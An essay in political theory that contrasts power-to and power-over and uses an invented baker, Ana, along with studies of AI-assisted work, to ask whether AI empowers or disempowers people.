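# Power to act and power over others: judging whether AI empowers or disempowers people

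## Two senses of power and a case in which they come apart

The word "power" has two main senses in political theory. Power-to is an agent's ability to bring about outcomes, as when a builder puts up a wall or a parliament changes a tax rate. Power-over is an agent's ability to get other agents to do what they would not otherwise do, as an employer can with staff or a court with a witness. Political theorists and sociologists have argued since the 1950s over which of the two they should study and whether they are distinct. The argument matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because the same technology can greatly extend what a person can do while taking over decisions that person used to have a say in.

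Both senses are much older than the modern debate. Abizadeh (2023), in *The Grammar of Social Power*, finds both in the work of the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes described power as a person's means of obtaining some future good. In *The Elements of Law* (1640), he had reasoned that because one man's power hinders another's, power is only the amount by which one exceeds the other, and equal powers cancel out. On that earlier view, a man can lose power because his neighbour has gained some, even if his own abilities haven't changed.

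AI can empower a person in one sense and disempower her in the other, as an invented example shows. Ana runs a bakery. Doing the accounts, writing a small program for taking orders, and drafting a lease or a supplier's contract used to take her about a month. With an AI assistant, she does it all in an afternoon. Over the same few years, automated systems have taken over several decisions that matter to her business. They set her credit limit, which a loan officer used to do, and her bakery's position in the delivery app's listings, which the app's staff used to decide. They also settle the planning rules, which used to be up to town officials and a panel of three residents on which Ana once sat.

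Ana seems to have gained power if we look at what she can do, because she now has time to attempt things like opening a second shop or pursuing a dispute with a supplier. But she seems to have lost power if we look at how decisions are made, because she no longer has a loan officer to persuade or a vote to cast.

That loss consists of two changes. Ana has less power over other people, because she can no longer sway an official or outvote a fellow panellist. The bank, the app company and the council may also have more power over her. The first change can happen without the second. If a town settled its planning rules by tossing a coin, Ana would lose her vote, but nobody would gain power over her.

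### Power as a hold over other people

Most twentieth-century definitions treat power as a relation between people, and the usual starting point is the German sociologist Max Weber. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) quotes his definition of power as the probability that someone within a social relationship will be able "to carry out his own will despite resistance". *Studying power*, a research guide from Who Rules America, classes this as "distributive" power, which concerns who has power over whom.

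Weber's sentence is less one-sided than that label suggests. Ekström and Stevanovic (2023), in *Conversation analysis and power*, find both senses in it, since it covers what actors can do as well as their influence over others. Abizadeh objects that "despite resistance" is a third idea, which later writers confused with power-over. For example, if Ana outbids a rival for a shop lease, she gets her way despite his resistance without getting him to do anything. If she persuades a miller to deliver at five in the morning, she gets him to do something he would not otherwise have done, and he may not resist.

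On a strict reading of Weber's definition, Ana's AI assistant adds to her power only where someone opposes her, such as a landlord whose lawyer used to write every clause of the lease. Her month of paperwork was tedious, but nobody opposed it, so the assistant's help with it does not count as added power.

The American political scientist Robert Dahl tried to make the idea precise enough to measure. Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), proposed that one party, A, has power over another, B, in so far as A can bring B to act in a way that B would not have acted otherwise. He began with traffic. A man on a street corner who "commands" drivers to keep to the right, as they already do, has no power over them, however well they seem to obey. A policeman who turns a stream of cars off the road they were following does have it. The difference lies in what the drivers would have done anyway, and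 Dahl wrote it as a difference between two probabilities:

M = P(B does x, if A does w) − P(B does x, if A does not do w)

Here x is the response A wants, w is the means A uses, and M (from the German *Macht*) is the amount of power. Dahl's example is a student, Jones, who has one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request doesn't change that chance, so M is zero. A threat to fail him in the course raises it to 99 in a hundred, so M is 0.98. M can also be negative, as when a father's requests to mow the lawn reliably send his son off swimming.

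Suppose Ana's loan officer raised her limit in 30 cases out of 100 when she only sent in the form, and in 60 when she also came to the bank and explained her books. Her power over the officer by means of a visit was the difference between the two probabilities, 0.3. If visits don't affect the automated system's decisions, the probabilities are equal and she has no power by that means. The same formula can measure the bank's power over Ana. If she leaves cash idle that she would have spent on an oven, because the system marks down businesses with thin reserves, the bank has power over her spending. This is true even if nobody at the bank intended it, because Dahl's measure doesn't depend on the intentions of whoever holds the power.

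Dahl did insist that A, the holder of power, be a person or a group of people. He granted that people also speak of having power relations with objects, but thought relations among human beings would give theorists enough to study. So a credit-scoring system cannot itself hold power over Ana in Dahl's sense, though the bank that runs it can. The planning rules are a harder case, because Dahl also required that the power holder's act come before the response. He gave the example of a company president whose orders the top officials always obey, until it turns out that the head of sales had suggested every one of those policies to him first. If a planning officer in Ana's town still signs each rule, but only ever signs what the software proposed the night before, she is in the president's position. But there may be no person in the position of the head of sales. We could look instead to the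 council that bought the software or the firm that built it, but possibly neither chose the rule in any ordinary sense.

Dahl also doubted that anyone could add up power. He could almost certainly get each of ten students to sit an exam on a Friday afternoon, while the New Haven police could stop about half of the students who parked near his office from overstaying the limit. Dahl thought any answer about who had more power would be arbitrary, because no valid scale combines the kind of response, the number of people and the change in probability. He was at least comparing two cases of power over people, and subtracting Ana's lost vote from her saved month looks even harder.

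### Pitkin's argument from ordinary language

The debate that Dahl started ran until the mid-1970s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even his sharpest critics seem to have conceded that power was power over others. They disputed how it worked and where to look for it. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin disputed the assumption itself. Her book *Wittgenstein and Justice* (1972) took up the later philosophy of Ludwig Wittgenstein, who had urged philosophers to find out what a word means by looking at how people use it. Pitkin held that this view of language also changes how we should understand human institutions and action.

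Pitkin objected to social scientists' habit of replacing the established uses of a word with one technical definition and then measuring the thing defined. Dahl had asked his readers to let him use "power", "influence" and "control" interchangeably, and to agree that power is a relation among people. Pitkin rejected both requests. According to Clegg's *The problem of definition*, she argued that Dahl's own prose showed the words were not interchangeable, since he used "power" and "influence" in phrases where the other word would have sounded odd. Clegg adds that one can have the power of speech but hardly the influence of it. Vinten (2025), in *Power*, a more recent study in the same Wittgensteinian manner, gives the example of Van Gogh, who has been enormously influential but was never very powerful.

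Pitkin began her positive argument with etymology. "Power" is related to the French *pouvoir*, which as a verb means "to be able". This suggested to her that power is whatever makes somebody able to do something: "capacity, potential, ability, or wherewithal". She agreed that "power over" is relational, since the phrase requires a second party. But "power to" needs only a verb after it, and a person may have the power to accomplish something entirely alone, without any relation to others. Other people are involved if the thing accomplished is itself social or political.

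Ana's afternoon at the accounts is such a case. Dahl's formula requires a B whose behaviour changes, and this case has none. A theorist who takes power to be a relation among people must say either that Ana's largest gain is not a gain in power, or that it becomes one only when it changes how somebody else behaves. Neither answer is absurd, but both differ somewhat from what people mean when they say that a tool has given someone the power to do her own books.

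If power is a capacity, a person can also have it without using it. In an example Vinten borrows from the philosopher Miranda Fricker, motorists keep off the double yellow lines because a traffic warden could fine them, even on days when she fines nobody. Similarly, the delivery app's power to drop Ana to the last page of the listings can affect her prices even if the company never drops her. When this kind of power-over is illegitimate, theorists call living under it domination.

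The argument from usage shows that English speakers use "power" in two senses, but the history of a word is weak evidence for which sense political science ought to care about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steven Lukes, a political theorist and one of Dahl's critics, objected in 1974 to defining power as power-to. He argued that this definition loses sight of the fact that people exercise power over other people, which is the reason for studying it in the first place. By 2005 Lukes had changed his mind and accepted that power is a capacity. His earlier worry still applies to Ana's case, because a survey that counted only what she can get done at her desk would record the saved month and miss the panel.

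Readers of Pitkin disagree about how sharply she meant to separate power-to from power-over. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts her among those who hold that the two are fundamentally different concepts, which no single account should try to combine. Parietti (2015), in *On the Concept of Power*, cites the same pages of her book as the forerunner of the view that power-over depends on a wider power-to. Parietti's own argument for that view is that Dahl defined power by what A "can" get B to do, and "can" means "has the power to". Pansardi (2011), in *'Power to' and 'Power over'*, treats the two as aspects of one concept. Ana's case does not depend on who is right, because power-to and power-over can move in opposite directions whether they are separate concepts or aspects of one.

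It does need one correction, because a planning rule is also an outcome. When Ana sat on the panel, she could help bring about a rule that let bakeries run their ovens before dawn, and now she cannot. Her power-to has therefore risen for things she can do by herself or with a machine, but fallen for some things she could do only through other people.

### What "empower" leaves out

Dahl complained that "power", unlike "influence" and "control", has no convenient verb. English does have "empower", but it means giving someone power and doesn't specify how they use it. It can take an infinitive, as in "the software empowers Ana to draft a lease". Slogans usually drop the infinitive, leaving "AI empowers people", which doesn't specify what people can now do. "Empower" also doesn't combine naturally with "over". Nobody would say that the software empowers Ana over her bank, so a speaker who wants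 to report a change in who controls whom has to use another word.

The verb "empower" on its own also makes power sound like a substance that somebody can hand out. The political theorist Iris Marion Young, whose criticism the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, attacked the idea of power as "a kind of stuff" that individuals have more or less of. She thought power was a relation that a theorist cannot understand apart from the institutions around it. Her criticism fits power-over better than it fits Ana's skill with a spreadsheet, but it explains why "Ana is more empowered than she was" sounds like a complete report, as though power were a single quantity that had increased. Because power has two senses, there are at least two things to assess. How they bear on each other is an open matter, and three questions about it need separate answers.

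Gains in ability could make up for lost control in two ways. Ana might be better off on the whole, with a busier shop and free evenings, and would accept the exchange if somebody offered it. Or she might use her new abilities to win the control back. For example, her assistant can draft an objection to a planning rule, work that once required a lawyer, but this helps only if somebody with the authority to change the rule reads objections.

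The gains can hide the loss. Ana notices the time she saves every week, but she notices the missing loan officer only when the bank turns her down. Even then, she can't tell what a conversation would have achieved, because Dahl's measure compares what happened with what would have happened if she had had one. If asked whether AI has empowered her, she will probably say yes, and she will be right about the paperwork.

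Ana's gain may have helped cause her loss, or the two may only have happened at the same time. Suppose every small business in the town can now produce an excellent loan application in ten minutes. A bank that used to receive forty applications a month receives four hundred, more than its officers can read, so it buys a system that can read them all. In this case, Ana's gain, repeated across the town, helped remove the loan officer she used to talk to. Alternatively, the bank might automate to save on salaries, and would have done so even if no baker had ever used an AI assistant. Ana could not tell which of these had happened. The difference still matters to her, because only in the first case would the town's businesses have had to give up some of their new speed to keep the loan officer.

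## What a person becomes able to do with AI

Ana's month of paperwork now takes an afternoon, but she may know no more about bookkeeping or contract law than she did before. In *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987), the political theorist Peter Morriss offers a way to describe this kind of gain. Like Pitkin, he holds that power is a form of ability. He then asks what form it takes and why people want to know who has it.

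### Effecting things, and two ways to miscount power

Morriss distinguishes affecting something, which means changing it, from effecting something, which means bringing it about. He writes that "you can affect, but not effect, a person". Suppose Ana complains to her flour supplier about late deliveries, and he takes offence and goes on delivering late. She has affected him, but she hasn't effected punctual deliveries. Morriss thinks power is a matter of effecting. On that view, Ana's complaint doesn't show that she has power over deliveries, but her finished accounts do show power, even if they affect nobody else. Lukes switched from "affecting" to "effecting" when he accepted that power is a capacity. His 2005 edition of *Power: A Radical View* defines power in social life as the ability to bring about significant effects.

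Power in this sense is a disposition, a fact about what would happen under certain conditions. So the traffic warden keeps her power on days when she fines nobody, just as sugar stays soluble in the packet. But unlike sugar, which has to dissolve in hot water, a person can choose not to use her power. Ana can have rye flour and a hot oven and still decide against baking rye bread.

Anyone who forgets that power is a disposition is likely to measure the wrong thing. One mistake is to equate a power with its use, which Morriss calls the exercise fallacy. Lukes thinks Dahl and his followers did this when they took the powerful to be whoever won the disputes they had observed. Another mistake, the vehicle fallacy, is to equate a power with the resources behind it. Lukes gives the example of the United States, whose superior forces in Vietnam and in postwar Iraq did not give it power over the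 outcomes.

It is easy to confuse what people can do with AI with how much they use it or whether they have access to it. A company that reports how many messages its customers sent last month is counting uses, which leaves out a shopkeeper who could draft a legal letter with AI but hasn't needed one. If a government reports how many households subscribe to an assistant, it is counting a resource, and some of those households will get very little done with it.

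The political scientist Keith Dowding thinks Morriss is too strict about resources. In *Power, Capability and Ableness* (2008), he argues that counting resources isn't a fallacy if we count them relative to what other people have, since what someone can do with money depends on how much everyone else has. A count of AI subscriptions would pass his test only if it also covered the assistants of Ana's competitors, her landlord and her bank.

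### Why anyone wants to know who has power

Lukes says he found only one writer, Morriss, who had asked what the concept of power is for. Morriss answers that people use it in practical, moral and evaluative contexts.

In practical contexts, people want to know who could help or harm them. Morriss borrows the political philosopher Brian Barry's remark that a society's powerful people must include those the CIA would want to bribe. In moral contexts, people want to know whom to hold responsible. Morriss thinks the connection between power and responsibility is mainly negative, because a person can escape blame by showing that she had no power to prevent what happened. An alibi works this way. If the planning officer in Ana's town can't change what the software proposes, he has an excuse when she complains.

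In evaluative contexts, people judge a whole society, and Morriss thinks they apply two separate standards. They can ask how far citizens have the power to meet their own needs and wants, or how far citizens are free from the power of others. People are impotent if their society fails the first standard and dominated if it fails the second. Morriss points out that a society can fail one without failing the other, so Ana's town could improve by one standard while getting worse by the other. He also holds that if people are powerless because of how their society works, that alone condemns the society, even if nobody intended it.

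Lukes agrees that powerlessness isn't always the work of the powerful, and calls the assumption that it is "the paranoid fallacy". But he thinks Morriss separates the questions too sharply. When poor people in a large city can't find decent housing, part of the cause is the uncoordinated behaviour of thousands of buyers, lenders and developers. Landlords who discriminate and politicians who could fix the problem and don't are also part of the cause, and Lukes counts them as powerful because they are responsible. In *Nobody to Shoot?* (Hayward and Lukes, 2012), a dialogue between the two, Clarissa Hayward disagrees. She thinks social constraints that nobody in particular controls can also be criticised as relations of power, provided that people could change them. The disagreement matters for the town's automated planning rules, which perhaps nobody chose. Morriss's view has an advantage here,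 because it lets Ana object to the arrangement before she has found anyone to blame.

### Caviar, pickles and the assistant

Ordinary English uses "able" in two senses. In Morriss's example, the rich are able to eat caviar, while the poor have to make do with pickles. Morriss uses *ability* for what a person could do in suitable circumstances, and *ableness* for what a person can do in their actual circumstances. The poor have the ability to eat caviar, since they could chew and digest it if somebody served it to them, but they lack the ableness.

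Ana's old seat on the planning panel shows the same difference. The panel had three members, so the seat gave her the ability to decide a question whenever the other two disagreed. On an evening when they agreed, she wasn't able to decide anything, however she voted.

Pansardi considers the distinction redundant, a charge that Morriss (2012) rejects in *A response to Pamela Pansardi*. Lukes finds the vocabulary artificial but keeps the idea under other names. He adds that a person can do the most here and now when few obstacles are in her way, while her ability across different circumstances is greater the more obstacles she could overcome. The assistant removed an obstacle for Ana by clearing away the paperwork, but that didn't in itself make her better at dealing with paperwork.

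This suggests that the assistant is part of Ana's circumstances. If somebody had given her a working assistant ten years ago, she could have typed her request in plain English and had her accounts done. She already had the ability, in the slightly odd sense in which poor people have the ability to eat caviar even when they can't afford it. Her ableness has grown without any change in her ability, because the assistant now exists and she can afford it.

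It seems more accurate to count Ana's rented assistant as part of her circumstances, and whatever she herself has learned as part of her ability. She may have learned how to phrase a request, how to spot a bad answer, or even some bookkeeping. People do often count equipment as part of a person. We say that a woman with an artificial leg has the ability to walk, without adding "in suitable circumstances". But the leg belongs to her and goes where she goes, while Ana's assistant runs on a company's computers under terms that the company can change. A model stored on Ana's own laptop would be closer to the leg, so there may be no sharp line.

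If Ana loses access to the assistant, her ableness drops the same day, and she is back to a month of paperwork. Her ability stays the same unless she has let her own skills lapse while using it. A bank deciding whether to lend to her this year mostly needs to know about her ableness, unless it wants to know how she would cope without the assistant, which depends on her ability.

### What people achieved in randomised trials

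Researchers can measure these separately by testing people with an assistant and then testing them again without it. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,174 adults in Argentina this way in late 2025. Each participant read an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a cafeteria, a food delivery service or an appliance shop. They had to work through a report containing text, a figure and a table, then write back with a diagnosis and a solution. The researchers gave about half of them, chosen at random, an assistant that used OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

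They divided participants into a more educated group, who had completed at least half of a college or university course, and a less educated group, who had not. The table gives average scores in standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely scores spread), relative to the average of the less educated group without AI.

| | Without AI | With AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less educated | 0 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
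| More educated | 0.55 | 1.38 | 0.83 |
| Gap between the groups | 0.55 | 0.14 | |

AI closed about three quarters of the gap, and less educated people with the assistant did much better than more educated people without it. If anything, these figures are low, because the researchers suspect that 13% of the people without the assistant used some other AI. The less educated group saved only about one minute out of eleven, so most of the gain was in the quality of what they wrote. Ana's gain is in speed, since she could always do her paperwork, but slowly.

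Right after the task, the researchers took the assistant away and asked everyone about the problem they had just worked on. Among less educated people, those who had used AI scored 0.17 SD higher than those who hadn't. Among the more educated, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. So most of the 1.24 was ableness, and perhaps a little was ability. Even the 0.17 is weak evidence of new ability, because someone who had read a correct diagnosis ten minutes earlier could repeat it.

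An earlier trial used a harder test and found no benefit once people lost access to ChatGPT. In the spring of 2024, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, gave data science tasks to consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, most of whom could barely code, and analysed the work of 487 people. The consultants with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher than those without it on a coding task, 20 points higher on statistics and 18 on prediction. On the coding task they came within 14 points of the firm's own data scientists, who worked without AI. Afterwards, the consultants answered five technical questions on related topics without ChatGPT, and those who had used it earlier did no better than those who hadn't. The researchers compare the tool to an exoskeleton, a wearable frame that adds strength only while a person has it on.

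Trials with novices can also show what strangers might now be able to do, which is a practical question in Morriss's sense. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), people without training answered biology questions relevant to biosecurity, some with AI models and some with only the internet, and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets of questions that had expert scores. These were tasks on a computer, so the result doesn't establish what the same people could do in a laboratory.

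AI raises some people's ableness more than others', and sometimes it lowers it. Cruces and colleagues describe a field experiment in which Kenyan entrepreneurs received business advice from an AI assistant. On average their revenues and profits didn't change, but the stronger businesses gained and the weaker ones lost. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI materials in a university course, offers an explanation. AI tends to help weaker users most when it carries expertise they lack or when its output is reliably good for the task. The Kenyan entrepreneurs got open-ended advice and had to work out for themselves which parts to follow. In Morriss's terms, how much ableness they got from the assistant depended on an ability to judge advice, which the assistant did not supply. Ana is in the same position when she asks whether to open a second shop, but probably much less so when she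 asks for help adding up invoices.

### Tasks a person directs and tasks the system completes

People can score well with AI while doing little of the work, so a good score doesn't show how much they did. In the Argentine trial, 64% of the replies from people who used the assistant contained AI text that they had copied and pasted whole. Cruces and colleagues also compared people by how much of the task they asked the assistant to help with and how long they spent on it. Heavy users scored about equally well whether they spent little time or longer, at 1.97 and 1.88 SD above people who asked for little help and spent little time. Once the assistant was gone, the heavy users who had spent little time were only 0.07 SD ahead of that comparison group, while those who had spent longer were 0.73 SD ahead. People chose how hard to work, so part of this difference may come from the kind of person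 who takes longer.

To say whether people have the power to bring about an outcome, we have to specify which outcome we mean. The hurried users got a good reply to their boss by asking for one. But many of them may not have brought about a reply that recommends what they themselves think best, because they may never have formed a view. An AI system can therefore increase a person's power to get a job finished without increasing her power to decide how it turns out.

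In the biology study, Zhang reports that the AI models often did better alone than the novices who were using them. On tasks where that happened, a novice would have done better to give the AI the question and accept its answer. The novices' scores also show why the vehicle fallacy is a mistake, since they had a very strong resource and didn't get its full benefit. But for the consultants, Wiles and colleagues deliberately chose problems that GPT-4 got wrong on its own, so a consultant who scored well had to be doing some of the thinking.

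In a 2026 software project, an AI system did nearly all of the labour while a person directed it. Bun is a program that runs code written in JavaScript. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move about half a million lines of it from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) estimates that this would have taken a small team a full year. Sumner did it in 11 days as the only engineer supervising Anthropic's model Claude. *The Rustification of Bun*, a summary posted on a programmers' forum, reports that the work cost about $165,000 and that Claude wrote up to 1,300 lines a minute, too fast for anyone to read as they appeared.

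Sumner directed the work by setting up the process. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, describes trial runs and "adversarial review", in which some AI agents look for faults in what others have written. Eleven days later, Willison inspected his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found signs that it was already running on the new version of Bun, so the port worked well enough to ship. The saving of a year is less certain, because it rests on Sumner's estimate and no second team did the job by hand. Sumner also works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

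That last fact matters for ableness too. Sumner had written Bun, and his knowledge of it was an ability few others shared. But he also worked for the company that makes Claude and had a version the public couldn't yet use. An equally good engineer at a small firm might have had the ability to direct the port and still not have been able to do it. Sumner could lose that access too. The newsletter writer Gergely Orosz recounts in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that when he met Sumner in San Francisco, the model was unavailable because the US government had imposed export controls. Sumner knew as much about Bun as he had the month before, but he could not have repeated those 11 days of work unless some other model could have done the job.

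## Whether power over people is a kind of power to do things

Sumner could not have repeated his port, because a government had used its power over a company. What he could do depended on the power some people had over others, and political theorists disagree about how general that kind of dependence is. Some hold that power over people is one kind of power to do things. Others think that in any real society, most of what a person can do depends on power over other people. The philosopher Amy Allen treats power to act and power over others as aspects of a single situation. Which view we take affects whether Ana's saved month and lost vote should be counted together, and what else should be counted with them.

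### Another person's conduct as an outcome

For Morriss, power over people is almost by definition a kind of power to do things. He defines power as the ability to effect outcomes, and what another person does is an outcome. Ana can use yeast to make dough rise and persuasion to get a miller to deliver at five in the morning, and in both cases she brings about something she wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also places Lukes's later work in this group, because the capacity to impose one's will on others is still a capacity.

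Dahl started instead with what one person gets another to do. On his formula, A's power over B is the difference that A can make to how B behaves. *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power* (Abizadeh, 2025) gives a counterexample. A would-be leader orders her subjects to march, and they loudly refuse. She has caused them to do something they would not otherwise have done, but she hasn't exercised power. Dahl's formula can exclude this case only if B's response must be the one A wants, and then his measure of power over people already refers to an outcome. Abizadeh makes this requirement explicit in his welcome test, which says that someone has the power to obtain an outcome if it would come about were she to favour it.

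A person can have power over someone without liking it. The philosopher John Stuart Mill deplored the authority that Victorian law gave him over his wife. On Abizadeh's analysis, Mill still had power over her, because he would have got his way about her if he had wanted to. He could not give up that power without a change in the law, so he lacked the power to free her. If power-over is a kind of power-to, Mill could have the one power and lack the other because they concern different outcomes.

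Abizadeh goes further than Morriss. He thinks people can have power without acting at all, which matters for AI assistants. His example is a mafia godfather whose henchmen guess what he wants and do it before he says anything. Dowding and Brian Barry would disagree, since both distinguish having power from passively benefiting from what others do, which Dowding calls "systematic luck". Abizadeh replies that the results would have been different if the godfather had wanted something else.

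Suppose Ana's assistant reorders flour before she notices that the sacks are low. If it would have ordered less had she wanted less, then by this test the full storeroom is in some sense her doing. If it orders the same amount for every bakery and that amount happens to suit her, she has been lucky, though she couldn't tell the two cases apart by looking at the storeroom.

### From Crusoe's shack to the prime minister

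Pansardi argues that this picture leaves out how people in a society come to be able to do anything. Her first example is Robinson Crusoe, who can build a shack on his island without anyone's agreement if he has the wood and the skill. To build a house in England, he would also need an owner willing to sell or let him the land, and he would need everyone else to leave the building alone.

A prime minister's power to dissolve parliament depends on other people even more. A man in England could nail the planks together by himself, but nobody can dissolve a parliament alone. Members have to give up their seats and officials have to organise an election once somebody has followed the right procedure. If they all ignored the procedure, the prime minister would have no such power.

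Pansardi concludes that "power to" and "power over" refer to the same facts. In a passage that Ekström and Stevanovic quote, she says they "both consist in the changing of someone else's incentive structure" and in getting a particular outcome. A person's incentive structure is all the advantages and disadvantages of the actions open to them. The landowner's incentive structure changes when Crusoe offers him money. On this view, "I have the power to build a house" and "I have power over the people who could stop me" describe the same situation.

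Morriss accepts the observation about houses and cites an earlier version of it from Adrian Mitchell's novel *Man Friday* (1975). In the novel, Friday goes home and tells his people that England is much colder, but that people there can live indoors only if they pay someone. The tribe's doctor asks whether the English are too foolish to build their own huts, and Friday explains that the land belongs to lords.

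Morriss denies that any of this belongs in the concept of power. He argues that our dependence on each other is a substantive fact about how we live, and that power remains an ability whether or not it involves other people. His own vocabulary can handle the English case, since a man who could build a house but has no land has the ability but lacks the ableness. Ableness also depends on circumstances, which include other people as well as the weather and the price of timber.

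He seems to be right about the word. Crusoe does have the power to build his shack, and a theory that had to call this something else would be tidier but less faithful to the word. Pansardi answered that a relational reading better captures how social and political theorists use "power", which may also be true, since they rarely study people living in isolation. The remaining disagreement is narrower than it first looks. Both think the Englishman needs other people's compliance, and they differ over whether to mention it in the definition of power or in a description of England.

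A second objection from Morriss is more serious. He wants a narrower use of "power over", and contrasts a highway robber with someone buying a car. The robber changes his victim's incentives by threatening him with a pistol. A customer who pays the asking price also gets the dealer to do something, namely hand over a car, but the dealer had set that price and was waiting for a buyer. Morriss also points out that "over" is a spatial metaphor, and there is little sense in which a customer stands above the dealer. Ana's subscription to her AI assistant is like the car purchase. She pays the listed price and the company supplies the service, but it would be odd to say she has power over the company.

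Pansardi's English house also raises a difficulty about who holds the power-over. If a stranger moved into Crusoe's new house, the courts would remove the stranger. The threat of removal changes strangers' incentives, but the state makes that threat, and it covers Crusoe's neighbours' houses too. So Crusoe's power to build may well depend on the state's power over people rather than on any that he holds himself. Ana could likewise gain a great deal of power-to while other institutions held all the power-over that made it possible.

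### Helpers, resisters and people affected

Abizadeh proposed a formula in 2021 that makes room for the people Pansardi was worried about while keeping outcomes at the centre. It has four parts besides the agent herself:

Agent V has social power in context c to the extent that V can bring about outcomes O with help from agents X and despite resistance from agents Y.

When Ana sat on the planning panel, she was V and the rule allowing ovens before dawn was O. Panellists who voted with her belonged to X, and those who voted against her belonged to Y. The context c included the law that gave the panel its authority. Abizadeh took the part about resistance from Weber and the part about assistance from the political theorist Hannah Arendt, who thought of power as people acting together. Either X or Y can be empty, so someone who gets her way with willing help and no opponents still has social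 power.

Assistance, which Abizadeh calls "power-with", doesn't require a shared plan. He distinguishes joint intentional action, strategic coordination and non-strategic coordination. Two bakers who agree to hire a van together are engaged in joint intentional action. If each instead times her deliveries around what she expects the other to do, they are coordinating strategically. If several bakers complain about the same pothole without knowing of each other, they are coordinating non-strategically, and their complaints may together get it filled.

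Abizadeh's 2025 paper adds a way to count someone's share in a joint result, which changes the earlier description of Ana's vote. He imagines three assassins pushing a car off a cliff when any two would be strong enough. The car would still go over if any one of them were absent, so by Dahl's standard, which compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise, none of the three contributed anything. Abizadeh thinks this is a mistake. Three different pairs could have pushed the car over, and each assassin belongs to two of them, so he calls each one a partial cause, with some degree of power-with.

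The same arithmetic applied to the panel. If all three members voted for early ovens, Ana's vote made no difference to the result, but it was part of two of the three pairs that could have passed the rule. When the other two voted for something she opposed, her vote neither changed the result nor helped to produce it. So her seat gave her both the chance to break a tie and a share in unanimous decisions, and she lost both when the software took over.

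The formula has no obvious place for Ana's AI assistant. Abizadeh reserves the word "agent" for beings that act on intentions. If the assistant acts on intentions, it belongs with the helpers in X. If it doesn't, it is part of the context, like an oven, and the helpers are the people who keep it running. Ana can get the same things done either way, but her work with the assistant counts as power-with in its own right only if the assistant is an agent.

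Kolodny (2023), in *Partners and Patients*, objects that the formula makes every agent's power social. If it allows for no helpers and no resisters, Crusoe satisfies it by building his shack, since he does so with nobody's assistance and despite nobody's resistance. Abizadeh could require that at least one of the two groups have a member. The objection might also trouble him less than Kolodny expects, because he later says that in a society even lifting a boulder is partly a social power. You can lift it only if others aren't disposed to stop you, and whether they are depends on who owns the boulder.

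Kolodny would replace the last part of the formula so that it no longer mentions overcoming resistance. He would define V's social power as the capacity to effect O with the assistance of X, "thereby affecting patients Y", where "patients" are the people affected, whether or not they resist.

The change matters for the bank that lends to Ana. Suppose its system lowers the credit limits of two thousand small businesses overnight, and none of them objects because none of them knows. On Weber's definition, it is hard to say what resistance the bank could have overcome. On Abizadeh's formula, the bank has power, but the slot for other parties is empty, so the businesses are left out. Kolodny's version includes all two thousand. This seems to describe automated decisions better, since they often affect people who had no occasion to resist.

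It also corrects a habit that Ekström and Stevanovic describe, in which theorists define power-to without mentioning its consequences for other people and so tend to regard it as consensual and legitimate in itself. An assassin's ability to kill is power-to without being either consensual or legitimate. Ana's dawn baking also has patients, meaning people it affects, if it wakes the people upstairs at four. She has no power over them in the sense of getting them to do something, so Kolodny's category is wider than power-over. Anyone using his category has to say separately whether someone also directs the people affected.

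### Allen's basketball coach

In *Rethinking Power* (1998), Allen criticizes other feminists for writing one-sidedly about power, some treating it as domination and others as empowerment, when women's experience included both. She distinguishes power-over, power-to and power-with. Zheng (2022), in *Reconceptualizing solidarity as power from below*, stresses that these are interrelated facets of power that presuppose one another, and that Allen doesn't mean them as separate kinds.

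In Allen's example, a basketball coach has power over her players because she can constrain their choices about when to practise and what to work on. If she is good at her job, the same constraints make them better players. Both are part of one relationship, so it would be wrong to describe only the orders or only the improvement. The example also shows why Allen distinguishes power-over from domination, a term she reserves for power-over that works against the people subject to it. Abizadeh agrees that those under someone's power may welcome it.

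Ana's relationship with the delivery app fits this description. The app brings her customers from streets where nobody had heard of the bakery. The company that runs it can also make her change how she sells her bread, because it sets how fast she has to fill an order and decides where she appears in the listings. An AI tutor that withholds the answer until a student has tried the problem would be closer to the coach, because the constraint itself produces the student's ability.

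The coach is a mild example because her interests mostly coincide with her players'. She wins when they play well. The app company does well if customers find good bread, but it may not much matter to the company whether the bread is Ana's. On Allen's account, we should look for both aspects of the relationship, but we would have to find out how they balance in a particular case.

It also fits some of Ana's circumstances better than others. The assistant that does her accounts and the software that sets the planning rules are different systems run by different organisations. Her gain from one and her loss from the other are not two aspects of one relationship just because both involve AI.

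### A common list without a common scale

Morriss and Abizadeh think power-over is a kind of power-to. If they are right, all of Ana's gains and losses can at least go on the same list, because finished paperwork, a higher credit limit and a planning rule are all outcomes she can or can't bring about. The natural next step is to add them up.

Dahl's difference between two probabilities seems a suitable unit. In the earlier example, a visit to the bank raised Ana's chance of a higher limit by 0.3. Suppose also that the other two panellists each voted for a proposal half the time, independently of each other. They would have split on half of all proposals, so Ana's voting for a proposal rather than against it raised its chance of passing by 0.5. For the paperwork, the difference depends on the deadline. The assistant raised her chance of finishing within a week from zero to one, but it didn't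 change her chance of finishing within six weeks, which she could always do.

| Change in Ana's power to bring about | Paperwork within a week | Paperwork within six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Finished paperwork | +1.0 | 0 |
| A higher credit limit, by visiting | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| A planning rule, by voting | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Total | +0.2 | −0.8 |

The two columns describe the same woman and events, but Ana comes out ahead or behind depending on how one outcome is worded. Splitting the paperwork into accounts, a lease and a program for taking orders would change the total again, and so would counting each month's accounts separately.

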